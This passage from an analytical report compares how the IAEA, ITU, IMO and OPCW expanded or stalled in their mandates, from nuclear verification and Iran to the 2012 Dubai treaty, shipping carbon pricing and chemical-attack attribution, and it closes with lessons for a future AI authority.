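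These differences are better explained by who would have had to bear the burden of the new rules than by the scale of the damage. The Fukushima accident forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, while Iraq never finished a bomb. The Additional Protocol fell mainly on states without nuclear weapons, which had already accepted inspectors, and it served the security of the strongest members. Amano's proposal would have sent foreign teams into American, Russian, Chinese and Indian reactors. The nuclear security programme required almost nothing of the states it helped, so few of them had reason to object.

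The cases also differed in other ways, though, and four are too few to separate the effects of those differences. The end of the Cold War made the great powers unusually cooperative in 1991, and the search of Iraq produced far better evidence than investigators normally get. By 2011, governments could also say they already had a safety convention.

### ZODIAC and growth by offering a service

The IAEA has also moved into subjects far from reactors and bombs. In June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Director General Rafael Grossi launched the Zoonotic Disease Integrated Action, or ZODIAC, which helps national laboratories detect diseases that can pass from animals to people. The project is connected to nuclear technology because some of its laboratory methods grew out of work with radioactive tracers. The IAEA and the UN's food agency already supported a network of veterinary laboratories,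 and the IAEA had been sending test kits to countries that lacked them.

ZODIAC didn't require an amendment to the IAEA's statute, which names health among the ends that atomic energy should serve. About 150 states have appointed a national coordinator. States that join receive training and equipment, but they don't have to report outbreaks or admit inspectors. The programme therefore widened the IAEA's work while giving it practically no authority over disease. It also depends heavily on donors, who could lose interest once the pandemic fades from memory. A body with laboratories and technical staff can expand in this way quite easily, even into a field where the WHO and others have a stronger claim.

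### Weapons material in nuclear-armed states

The IAEA has made much less progress with nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which they choose which civilian material and plants the agency may inspect, and can generally withdraw them later. In 1993 the United States put 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards, but it could have withdrawn them at will, as Shea notes in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

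The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, was an attempt to go further. Russia and the United States had more weapons material than they needed after the Cold War, and they worked with the IAEA on a way to place some of it under permanent monitoring. Thomas Shea headed the agency's office for the project throughout. The parties considered four levels of ambition:

1. Accept only unclassified material.
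2. Accept classified forms of the material, without checking whether they came from warheads.
3. Confirm that the items were warheads or particular warhead parts.
4. Follow the weapons from the moment of their removal from missiles or aircraft.

They chose the second. The first would not have required a new system, and the third and fourth raised much greater security problems.

Even so, inspectors would have been measuring objects whose shape and composition were secret. The NPT forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build weapons, and IAEA inspectors come from many countries. The answer was an information barrier, a system that takes sensitive measurements but shows the inspector only whether an object has passed or failed. For plutonium it would have worked as follows:

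1. A detector reads the gamma rays from a sealed container to establish that there is plutonium inside.
2. The same readings show whether there is at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as there is in Russian and American weapons.
3. A count of neutrons, combined with the gamma readings, gives the mass, which must exceed a minimum set for that facility.

Inspectors would get much less information this way than from ordinary safeguards on plutonium. The host also had to be sure that the equipment would not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to show a pass. The working group designed its sampling on the assumption that diverting about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could matter strategically.

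By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA. They had also settled most of the arrangements for one storage site each, at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. In 2002 the working group reported that it had found "no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA" from doing the job. The two governments declared the project a success and closed it, leaving each country free to sign its own agreement, but neither has done so.

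Shea blames politics more than technology. The Bush administration rejected a disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. A separate deal in 2000 on disposing of surplus plutonium had already drawn attention away from the initiative. Other American officials negotiated that deal, and the IAEA first heard of it when the talks were nearly over. Shea had an interest in showing that his project had worked, and he concedes that significant practical issues remained. But both governments endorsed the technical conclusion, so his explanation is probably right.

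Shea and Rockwood argue that the model contract could still be the basis for new agreements, but the prospects are poor. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. A UN expert group on checking disarmament is due to start work in January 2027, but its task is to study techniques. Even if the two countries had carried out the initiative in full, it would have covered only material they had chosen to release from their weapons programmes, not deployed weapons or the systems that control them.

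### The dispute over weapons design

A state can do much of the work on a bomb without any nuclear material, for example by testing detonators or running computer models of an explosion. Lawyers disagree about whether the IAEA may investigate such work. The standard agreement applies safeguards to nuclear material "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to weapons.

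A narrow reading of the agreement leaves out weapons design work. States agreed to have their nuclear material checked, and an agency that could follow every suspicion about explosives would eventually ask to enter ordinary military bases. The American lawyer Daniel Joyner made this argument about Iran. A broader reading starts from the agreement's purpose. A secret bomb design is one of the best signs that a state also has secret material, and an agency that must find the material before it investigates may act too late.

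The IAEA has mostly taken a middle position. In 2006 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that the agency had limited legal authority to investigate weapons work without some link to nuclear material. The agency continued to ask Iran about such work, with the Board's backing. In 2011 it published detailed evidence about detonators and explosive tests. Iran called the evidence forged and for years kept inspectors away from Parchin, a military site where some of the tests had allegedly taken place.

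A political deal, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, bypassed the disagreement. Under it, Iran answered some of the questions and allowed sampling at Parchin. The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a bomb until the end of 2003, with some later activity, and the Board closed the inquiry. The deal also banned several kinds of design work, but by 2017 its members were arguing about inspections again, because Russia denied that the IAEA had any mandate to check compliance with the ban.

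The middle position is the easiest to defend because it treats design work as a clue to undeclared material, which is clearly within the IAEA's mandate. The agency also relied on it later to reopen questions about Iran's past. Traces of uranium at undeclared sites gave inspectors a reason to ask what had gone on there, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three of these sites had been part of a structured secret programme until the early 2000s.

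### Iran from 2025 to the end of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in almost twenty years, as Reuters reported in *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025). The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

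Inspectors returned to the Russian-built power plant at Bushehr in late August. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution demanding more information. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but had not entered any of the bombed ones.

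The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. Washington and Tehran then reached an interim deal, and in June Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. Tehran said the visits would happen only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The same month, the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to state that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons.

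In November Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The largest unknown is a stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Grossi has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month but have not seen it since June 2025. They also don't know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is.

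Grossi told the Board on 19 November 2026 that Bushehr was the only place his inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

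Iran's explanation is partly convincing. Until early 2026 it let inspectors into undamaged sites but not bombed ones, which is consistent with a fear of helping the next attack. It has also complained about a $20 million American reward for information on its programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. But Iran was obstructing inquiries well before the bombing. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, after the United States had abandoned the 2015 deal, and the Board's finding of June 2025 concerned failures going back to 2019. Iran is now withholding the basic accounting for nuclear material that it accepted in the 1970s, as well as the additional access it once allowed under the protocol.

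Syria, by contrast, increased its cooperation with the IAEA in 2026. Israel had destroyed a secret reactor there in 2007, and Bashar al-Assad's government obstructed the agency's investigation for years, even after the Board found Syria in breach in 2011. The government that replaced Assad opened the site in August 2026. It had also told the agency about an undeclared store of nuclear material, and 73 tonnes of natural uranium are now under safeguards, according to *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (2026), from the Syrian state news agency SANA. The Board closed the case by consensus on 9 September. The IAEA had gained no new powers over Syria by then, and at the same meeting the Danish foreign ministry's *IAEA Board of Governors* statement still urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force.

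## Why telecommunications and shipping bodies widened and then stalled

The nuclear agency gained the most power when the burden fell on states other than the strongest ones. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) help test whether that holds elsewhere. Each took on several new subjects over many decades, then stalled on another. Much of each body's design stayed the same, so comparing its earlier expansions with the one that stalled makes it easier to see what differed.

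### From the telegraph to radio

Twenty states founded the ITU in Paris in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union. Before then, telegraph lines did not connect across some borders, so clerks had to write telegrams out and hand them to the next country's office. In 1885 the members added a few paragraphs on telephone calls to their telegraph rules. This was easy because the same ministries ran both services in much of Europe.

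Radio was harder because Marconi's company, which dominated the business, stood to lose. It told its operators not to exchange messages with stations that used competitors' equipment. Germany, home of the main competitor, called a conference in 1903, but Britain and Italy, which had ties to Marconi, held out. In 1906 Britain and other governments signed a treaty that required coastal stations to accept ships' messages whatever equipment the ships used. In 1912, less than three months after the Titanic sank, governments extended this duty to messages between ships. The telegraph union's office in Berne did the paperwork for the radio treaty, and in 1932 governments merged the telegraph and radio treaties and gave the union its present name.

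Strong states wanted radio rules out of self-interest. Two transmitters on the same frequency can drown each other out, so even a great power can't use radio well if its neighbours ignore which frequencies it uses. The ITU extended its work to satellites in 1963 for the same reason.

### How the internet split the ITU

Engineers and companies built the internet mostly outside the ITU, and volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force wrote most of the technical standards. In 1997 the ITU's secretary-general backed a plan to reorganise internet domain names under an agreement the ITU would look after. The US State Department complained that the ITU's staff had acted without the members' authority. In 1998 the US government instead supported a new non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinated domain names under a US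 government contract until 2016.

The ITU nevertheless kept expanding into internet issues. *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), published by the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the existing arrangements, dates this growth to the ITU's 1998 plenipotentiary, the conference its members hold every four years to set its direction. Since then the ITU has done more and more studies on computing and the internet, while its members have argued about how far its work should extend.

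In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries exchange calls and pay each other for them. Several governments wanted the new version to cover the internet. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and others drafted a proposal that would have given governments a right to manage internet names and addresses, but withdrew it during the conference. European phone companies wanted websites to pay for the traffic they sent. Google ran a public campaign against the conference, and the US House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 to oppose giving the ITU control over the internet.

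The final treaty was much milder than those proposals. It didn't mention the internet by name, and its first article excluded the content of communications. Access Now, a digital rights group that attended with the Swedish delegation, noted that the text contained nothing on routing traffic or making senders pay. The disputed parts were:

- an article on the security of networks
- an article on "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", meaning spam
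- unclear wording about which companies the treaty covered
- a line recognising states' right of access to international telecommunication services
- a separate, non-binding resolution calling for all governments to have an equal role in governing the internet

Supporters thought these were modest responses to real problems. Spam clogged expensive connections in poor countries, and many governments disliked the United States' special role in ICANN. Opponents replied that a government has to look at messages to decide which are spam, so a rule on spam could serve as a pretext for censorship. They also feared that each later revision would go further, which was probably the more important worry, given how little the text required. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* reported that even the American ambassador, Terry Kramer, conceded a large gap between the possible and likely consequences.

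The ITU's secretary-general had promised that members would decide by consensus. On the second-to-last day, Iran called for a vote on the line about states' access, and it passed 77 to 33. The United States then announced that it would not sign.

*89 nations sign controversial UN telecom treaty* (Khalil, 2012) reported that 89 states signed the treaty and 55 did not. IFEX (2012), a network of free-expression groups, listed the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain among the 55. Not all of the others opposed the treaty, since many delegations said they first had to consult their capitals. According to ITU's *How many countries signed the treaty on the spot in Dubai?*, the treaty replaced the 1988 version only among the states that joined it, and the rest stayed under the old one.

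Ten months earlier, the ITU's members had revised the rules on radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Satellite Markets' *153 countries Sign Treaty Governing Spectrum and Satellite orbits at WARC 2012* (2012) reported 153 signatures from the 165 states that attended. The difference in subject probably explains why nearly every state signed this treaty and only about three-fifths signed the Dubai one. The ITU's design can't explain it, because the body, its members and the year were the same. A state that rejects the frequency rules risks interference with its own broadcasts and satellites, but the United States could reject the Dubai treaty and lose almost nothing, because its companies could keep using the internet as before.

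The split has lasted through three expert groups that the ITU has convened on the treaty since 2016. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that members still disagree on whether having two versions is a problem. One group of members surveyed phone operators in its region and found none that used the treaty, while another group's survey found operators that did. Some members wanted to revise the treaty to cover newer subjects, including AI, and others thought a treaty too inflexible for fast-moving technology. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states that wants a revision, listed the options the experts left open: suspend the talks, reconvene the group, or call another treaty conference.

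### What the ITU decided about AI

AI entered the ITU's work more easily than the internet did. ITU staff launched a yearly summit, AI for Good, in 2017, and the ITU's plenipotentiary conference adopted a resolution on AI in 2022. According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), by March 2026 the secretariat counted more than 100 AI activities and over 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation. They cover topics such as running phone networks with AI, compressing images, and checking the identity of AI agents. The secretariat had also asked for more money for this work, and it helps run the UN's scientific panel on AI.

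ITU members met again in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. They agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and best practices, and help developing countries build skills (Gibson, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, 2026). None of this gives the ITU power to test AI models or stop a company from releasing one. The Internet Society, which opposes a larger role for the ITU in the internet, had said before the meeting that it could support AI studies that stayed within the ITU's technical remit and did not duplicate other bodies' work. The conference also adopted the ITU's first resolution on exploring the Moon (Arete News, *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications*, 2026).

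The internet remained contentious. Before the conference, some members proposed reopening treaty negotiations, and others proposed ending the reviews. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that 158 of the 179 states present signed the conference's Final Acts. But the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how members had settled that dispute, and only authorised users could read the provisional text.

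### From safety at sea to oil and port security

The IMO began with a narrower job than the ITU's. Governments signed its founding treaty in 1948, but several big shipping countries feared it would interfere in their business, and the treaty took effect only in 1958. The new body dealt mainly with safety. In 1959 it took over a 1954 treaty on ships dumping oil at sea, so it had a small role in controlling pollution from the start.

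On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon hit a reef off Cornwall with about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil on board. Oil reached the beaches of Britain and France, and the British government eventually bombed the wreck to burn off the rest. The law was unclear on whether a coastal state could act against a foreign ship outside its own waters, and on who had to pay. Within weeks the IMO's council drew up a programme of work. Governments agreed treaties on both questions in 1969. In 1973 they adopted MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, and gave the IMO a permanent environment committee. As at IOM, governments changed the founding treaty only after the new work had begun. Amendments adopted in 1975, which took effect in 1982, added pollution to the treaty's stated aims.

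The 1973 MARPOL treaty cost shipowners and oil companies money, and few governments ratified it at first. The United States pressed for stricter rules and, after a run of tanker accidents near its coasts in the winter of 1976–77, threatened to impose its own. A conference in 1978 strengthened MARPOL and made it easier to join, and it came into force in 1983.

The IMO's treaties of the early 1970s also changed how members update technical rules. Previously, an amendment took effect only once two-thirds of the parties had accepted it, which could take many years. Under the new procedure, called tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. An amendment to MARPOL's annexes is blocked if a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties have half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage.

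The IMO took on port security soon after the attacks of September 2001. American officials worried that terrorists could use a ship as a weapon or hide a weapon in a container. The IMO's assembly ordered a review that November, and in December 2002 governments adopted a security code for ships and, for the first time in such detail, for the ports that serve them. The code took effect in July 2004. Governments carry out the checks, so the IMO gained a new subject and new rules but no inspectors. The code was expensive, but the United States, the IMO's strongest member, wanted it badly and could turn away ships that did not comply.

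### The Net-Zero Framework

Shipping produces around 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to work through the IMO to limit these emissions, so the IMO's members had some authority to act on them from the start. In July 2011 the parties to MARPOL's annex on air pollution adopted binding efficiency standards for new ships by 49 votes to 5, with China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among those voting against. In 2023 the IMO's members set a target of net-zero emissions by or around 2050.

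The Net-Zero Framework was their plan for getting there. It would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes and limit the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy used, counting those from making the fuel. Each year has two limits. A ship that meets the stricter one owes nothing and earns credits if it does better. A ship that misses it has to buy "remedial units", and pays much more for the part of its emissions above the looser limit. At the starting prices, a ship above both limits would owe

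$$C = E\,[\,380\,(g-b) + 100\,(b-d)\,]$$

where $C$ is the cost in dollars, $E$ is the energy used in megajoules, $g$ is the ship's emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, $b$ is the looser limit and $d$ is the stricter one. In 2028 the limits would have been 4 and 17 per cent below the 2008 average of 93.3 grams per megajoule. A ship that burned 10,000 tonnes of fuel at that average, or about 400 million megajoules, would have owed roughly $1.05 million. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner fuels and help developing countries.

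In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The American delegation had already walked out. To become binding, the framework still needed a two-thirds vote at a special session in October, after which tacit acceptance would apply.

A week before that session ended, three members of the American cabinet threatened governments that supported the framework. The possible penalties included closing US ports to those countries' ships, extra port fees, visa restrictions on crews, and sanctions on officials. President Trump called the framework a "scam". On 17 October member states voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn the session for a year, which needed only a simple majority.

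The threats probably changed the result. The United States had also opposed the draft in April and lost heavily, and the text was essentially the same six months later. But the two votes were on different questions, since a government could want more time without rejecting the plan. Some governments also had real doubts about the cost of food imports and about rules the IMO had yet to write.

Talks continued through 2026, and the framework emerged from a September round largely intact, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). A working group in November ended without an agreed text, although University College London researchers found that most states that spoke still supported the design approved in 2025 (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026).

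Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations now also argued that mandatory payments fell outside MARPOL's air pollution annex. This is strictly an objection about mandate, and it has some force because earlier rules under the annex did not collect money for a fund. But the framework is an amendment to the annex, so by adopting it, the annex's parties would give the authorization that the objectors say is missing.

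The environment committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and never reconvened the special session. Members agreed instead on an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a single limit would replace the two limits at first, then split in two at an unstated date. Companies could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. That idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest.

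IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to hold a vote. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that he thought forcing one could damage later work on guidelines and verification, which the IMO can't do without its members. Tonga objected that the outline merely postponed the hard arguments. The next talks, on the new text rather than the 2025 framework, are due in April 2027.

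The shipping industry was not the main opponent. Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' main association, was disappointed that IMO members had not reached a deal. The association wants a single set of IMO rules to replace separate charges such as the European Union's, which have covered shipping since 2024.

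### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | Shock | Cost to powerful members | Rival bodies | How members decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU: radio, 1903–32 | Marconi's boycott, then the Titanic | Moderate, for Britain and Italy | None | Each state ratifies | Binding rules |
| IMO: oil pollution, 1967–83 | Torrey Canyon | Moderate, but the US wanted more | Few | Each state ratifies | Binding rules |
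| IMO: port security, 2001–04 | September 2001 attacks | Accepted by the US, which wanted the rules | Few | Two-thirds, then tacit acceptance | Binding rules |
| IMO: ship efficiency, 2011 | None | Low | UN climate talks | Two-thirds, then tacit acceptance | Binding rules |
| ITU: internet, 2012 | None | High, for the US | ICANN and the engineers' bodies | Majority can adopt, each state chooses whether to sign | 89 signed, 55 did not |
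| ITU: AI, 2017–26 | Rapid progress in AI | Very low | Many | Consensus in 2026 | More work, no binding rules |
| IMO: carbon pricing, 2025–26 | None | High, for the US and Saudi Arabia | EU carbon market, UN climate talks | Two-thirds to adopt, simple majority to adjourn | Adoption deferred twice |

In the table, three of the four expansions that produced binding rules followed a disaster or an obvious breakdown, and neither of the two failed attempts did. The exception is the IMO's efficiency standards, which its members adopted without such a shock. Shocks may not be a separate cause, though, because they tend to help by changing what powerful governments want, as happened after September 2001.

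Competition from other bodies explains less of the stalling. The IMO adopted binding climate rules in 2011 even though the UN's climate talks covered the same issue, and the ITU's AI work has grown even though many other bodies work on AI. But rival bodies mattered a great deal at the ITU's 2012 conference in Dubai, where the United States lost little by refusing the new treaty because other bodies already handled internet governance.

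The IMO used the same voting rule for the efficiency standards and for carbon pricing, so the rule alone can't explain why the standards passed and carbon pricing stalled. Differences between the two bodies' rules may explain why their failures took different forms. In Dubai the majority could go ahead because no country had to join. At the IMO a new rule can affect even countries that stay out, because MARPOL members must hold visiting ships to its standards whatever flag they fly. The United States could not simply ignore the framework, so it had more reason to stop other countries from adopting it.

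The burden on powerful members best distinguishes the expansions that succeeded from those that failed, but this explanation needs refining. Britain resisted the radio rules in 1903 but signed them three years later. China lost the vote in 2011, and the United States lost in April 2025. A powerful member's objection stopped an expansion when that member could do without the new rules, as in Dubai, or was prepared to punish other governments for supporting them, as in October 2025. The size of the charge mattered less. At early December 2026 prices, it would have added only 12 to 16 per cent to the fuel costs of the ship in the example above in Singapore or Rotterdam. American officials objected at least as much to the idea that an international body could levy something like a tax.

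Seven episodes from two bodies can't prove this explanation, and anyone who fills in the cost column already knows how each episode ended, which could bias the entries. The United States was the main opponent in both failures, so they can't show whether any other powerful state could have done the same. Both failures also happened after 2010, when relations among the great powers were getting worse. The comparison with the past is looser than it looks because the ITU has grown from 20 members to 194 and now includes many governments that want different things from it. The IMO's members may also still adopt a carbon price in 2027, in which case that episode would be a delay rather than a failure. Evidence from elsewhere supports the explanation, including the nuclear agency's record and the American rejection in 2001 of inspections for the biological weapons treaty, but the latter was also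 an American decision.

An AI authority could probably add voluntary standards on biosecurity as easily as the ITU added AI, but its founders would have to choose between the two kinds of failure if they wanted binding rules. If members could opt out of rules on a new subject, they might split into two groups under different treaties, as the ITU's members did. Such a split would be awkward for phone companies but much worse for rules on dangerous pathogens, because one unregulated supplier may be enough to defeat them. If the rules bound every member, a powerful government that disliked them would have good reason to fight the whole proposal, as the United States did at the IMO.

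## When wider powers cost a body its legitimacy

Legitimacy is the belief, among governments and publics, that a body has the right to exercise its powers. International bodies depend heavily on this belief because they can rarely force anyone to comply. Governments often reject a rule or lose a vote and still accept that the body had the right to deal with the matter. The United States, for example, fought the International Maritime Organization's carbon price without leaving the organization. The damage is greater when governments stop accepting that the body has that right.

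### What legitimacy is and how its loss shows

Legitimacy depends on what people accept, which can differ from what the law permits. An independent commission called NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because the commission thought diplomacy had run out. Members can also reject a lawful decision, as the United States did when it stopped paying UNESCO after a vote to admit Palestine.

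An effective body can also lack legitimacy. FATF listings change the behaviour of governments that never had a vote on its rules, and many of them resent it. Legitimacy differs from popularity too, since people can dislike a decision and still comply with it, as losing parties usually do in court. Legitimacy matters most in those cases, when complying means a government has to give something up.

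Researchers cannot directly observe whether governments consider a body legitimate, so they infer it from what governments say and do. But each sign of lost legitimacy can have another cause.

| Sign | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Public dispute | Bessent's attack on the IMF in 2025 | A speech aimed at voters at home |
| Unpaid or cut budgets | The Soviet and French refusal to pay for peacekeeping | A shortage of money |
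| Refused access | Iran's treatment of inspectors since June 2025 | Fear of attack, or something to hide |
| Rival bodies | The International Renewable Energy Agency, founded in 2009 | A sensible division of work |
| Withdrawal | The American departure from the WHO in 2026 | A general dislike of international bodies |

### Who may name the culprit in a chemical attack

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. All the parties sit in the OPCW's Conference, 41 of them sit on its Executive Council, and its Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors.

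Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and under threat of American and French strikes. Reports of chemical attacks continued. An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. To identify those responsible, the UN Security Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015, run by the UN and the OPCW, and ordered Syria to cooperate with it.

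The joint investigators blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and the Syrian state for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They blamed the Islamic State group for other attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed a resolution to extend the investigators' mandate beyond November 2017, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2020).

In March 2018 someone used novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in the English town of Salisbury. Reports of a chemical attack on Douma, near Damascus, followed in April. On 29 May eleven countries asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference, which met four weeks later. Britain and 30 other states proposed that OPCW staff name perpetrators. According to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, opponents proposed five amendments and lost all five votes. The proposal then passed by 82 votes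 to 24, with 26 abstentions.

The decision passed with 77 per cent of the votes cast, above the two-thirds that the treaty requires, but only about 42 per cent of the members voted for it. Russia, China, Iran and Syria voted against, and so did India and South Africa. India objected that members normally decided by consensus, that they had not had time to consult properly, and that the decision gave the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers".

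The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, required the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria wherever the fact-finding mission had found likely use of chemical weapons and the joint investigators had not reported. If a member asks, the decision also lets the Director-General help it identify the perpetrators of an attack on its territory.

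### Russia's objection and the reply

Kalamanov (2018) set out Russia's legal case in *On the Results of the Vote on the British Draft Decision*. He argued that no OPCW organ had a mandate to assign blame for breaking the treaty, so members could add one only by amending the treaty. He also argued that only the Security Council can coerce states, and that assigning blame is an important part of that power.

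Supporters replied that the treaty already covered the task. It allows the Conference to decide any matter within the treaty's scope, review compliance, and act to promote the treaty's purpose. They also limited the new job to establishing and reporting facts. The secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team, which does this work, cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty, which is still up to the members.

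Russia's argument about the Security Council is the weaker of its two, because it would leave attribution to a body where Russia had just vetoed it. The lawyer Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, concluded that the decision was unlawful, but even he accepted that establishing responsibility is not in itself enforcement. His own objection concerns the division of work inside the OPCW. He argued that verifying what weapons a state possesses is a different task from attribution, which establishes what the state did in a war. He thought the treaty gave the secretariat only a supporting role, and that the Conference had given it open-ended authority. He also cited the 1996 opinion on the WHO, in which the Court held that a procedurally correct vote cannot give an organization a power it lacks.

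Two passages in the treaty weaken his argument. The first, which he quotes, has the secretariat carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. The second, in the verification annex, requires investigators of an alleged attack to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision cites the second passage and follows its wording closely. Orakhelashvili could fairly answer that tracing a weapon is a smaller step than naming the person who ordered its use, but the decision was probably still lawful. It was also authorised expansion, since the members approved it by a formal vote, and it increased the OPCW's authority over its existing subject without adding a new one.

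### What the investigators found

The team started work in June 2019 and has issued five reports, using the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe".

| Report | Attack | Who the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017: sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian Air Force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018: chlorine | Syrian Air Force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018: chlorine, 43 people killed | Syrian Air Force |
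| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015: sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016: chlorine, 35 named people injured | Syrian Air Force |

The OPCW team interviewed witnesses and analysed flight data for its first report, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. The OPCW's *Reasonable grounds to identify Syrian Arab Air Forces as perpetrators* (2023) summarises the finding that a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma.

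Assad's government never cooperated with the team. The government that replaced it gave the team full access to Syria for the first time for the fifth report, for which the team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples (OPCW, 2026).

### Whether cooperation suffered

The first damage was to consensus on the budget. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a budget that funded attribution, one vote short of the required two-thirds of all members. The Conference passed the budget in November by 99 votes to 27. The opposition did not grow after that. Russia tried to block the next budget as well and lost by 106 votes to 19, according to Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe*.

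Russia then turned to withholding money. In a statement to the Conference, the Russian Federation (2023) called any spending on attribution from the regular budget unacceptable. In December 2023, according to the Armenian news site 1lurer.am (2023), its foreign ministry said Russia and some partners would keep withholding the part of their dues that pays for the attribution team.

Agreement on the treaty as a whole also became harder. Members hold a review conference every five years. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that the 2018 conference ended without an agreed document, partly because of attribution. In 2023, Russia and its partners objected to nearly three dozen of more than 200 paragraphs, including passages on the team's work, according to FDD (2023), an American advocacy group hostile to Russia.

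But the members kept cooperating on much else. In November 2019, seventeen months after the vote, they agreed to the first change ever to the treaty's list of chemicals, which put novichoks under its strictest controls. Russia had submitted proposals of its own and joined the consensus. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. No state has left the OPCW over attribution.

Some of the hostility also started before the decision. On 13 April 2018, ten weeks before the vote, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military officers preparing to hack the OPCW's networks. Later, the war in Ukraine isolated Russia more than attribution did. In 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time (*Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board*, The Moscow Times, 2023). In November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth year running, with 46 votes, according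 to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

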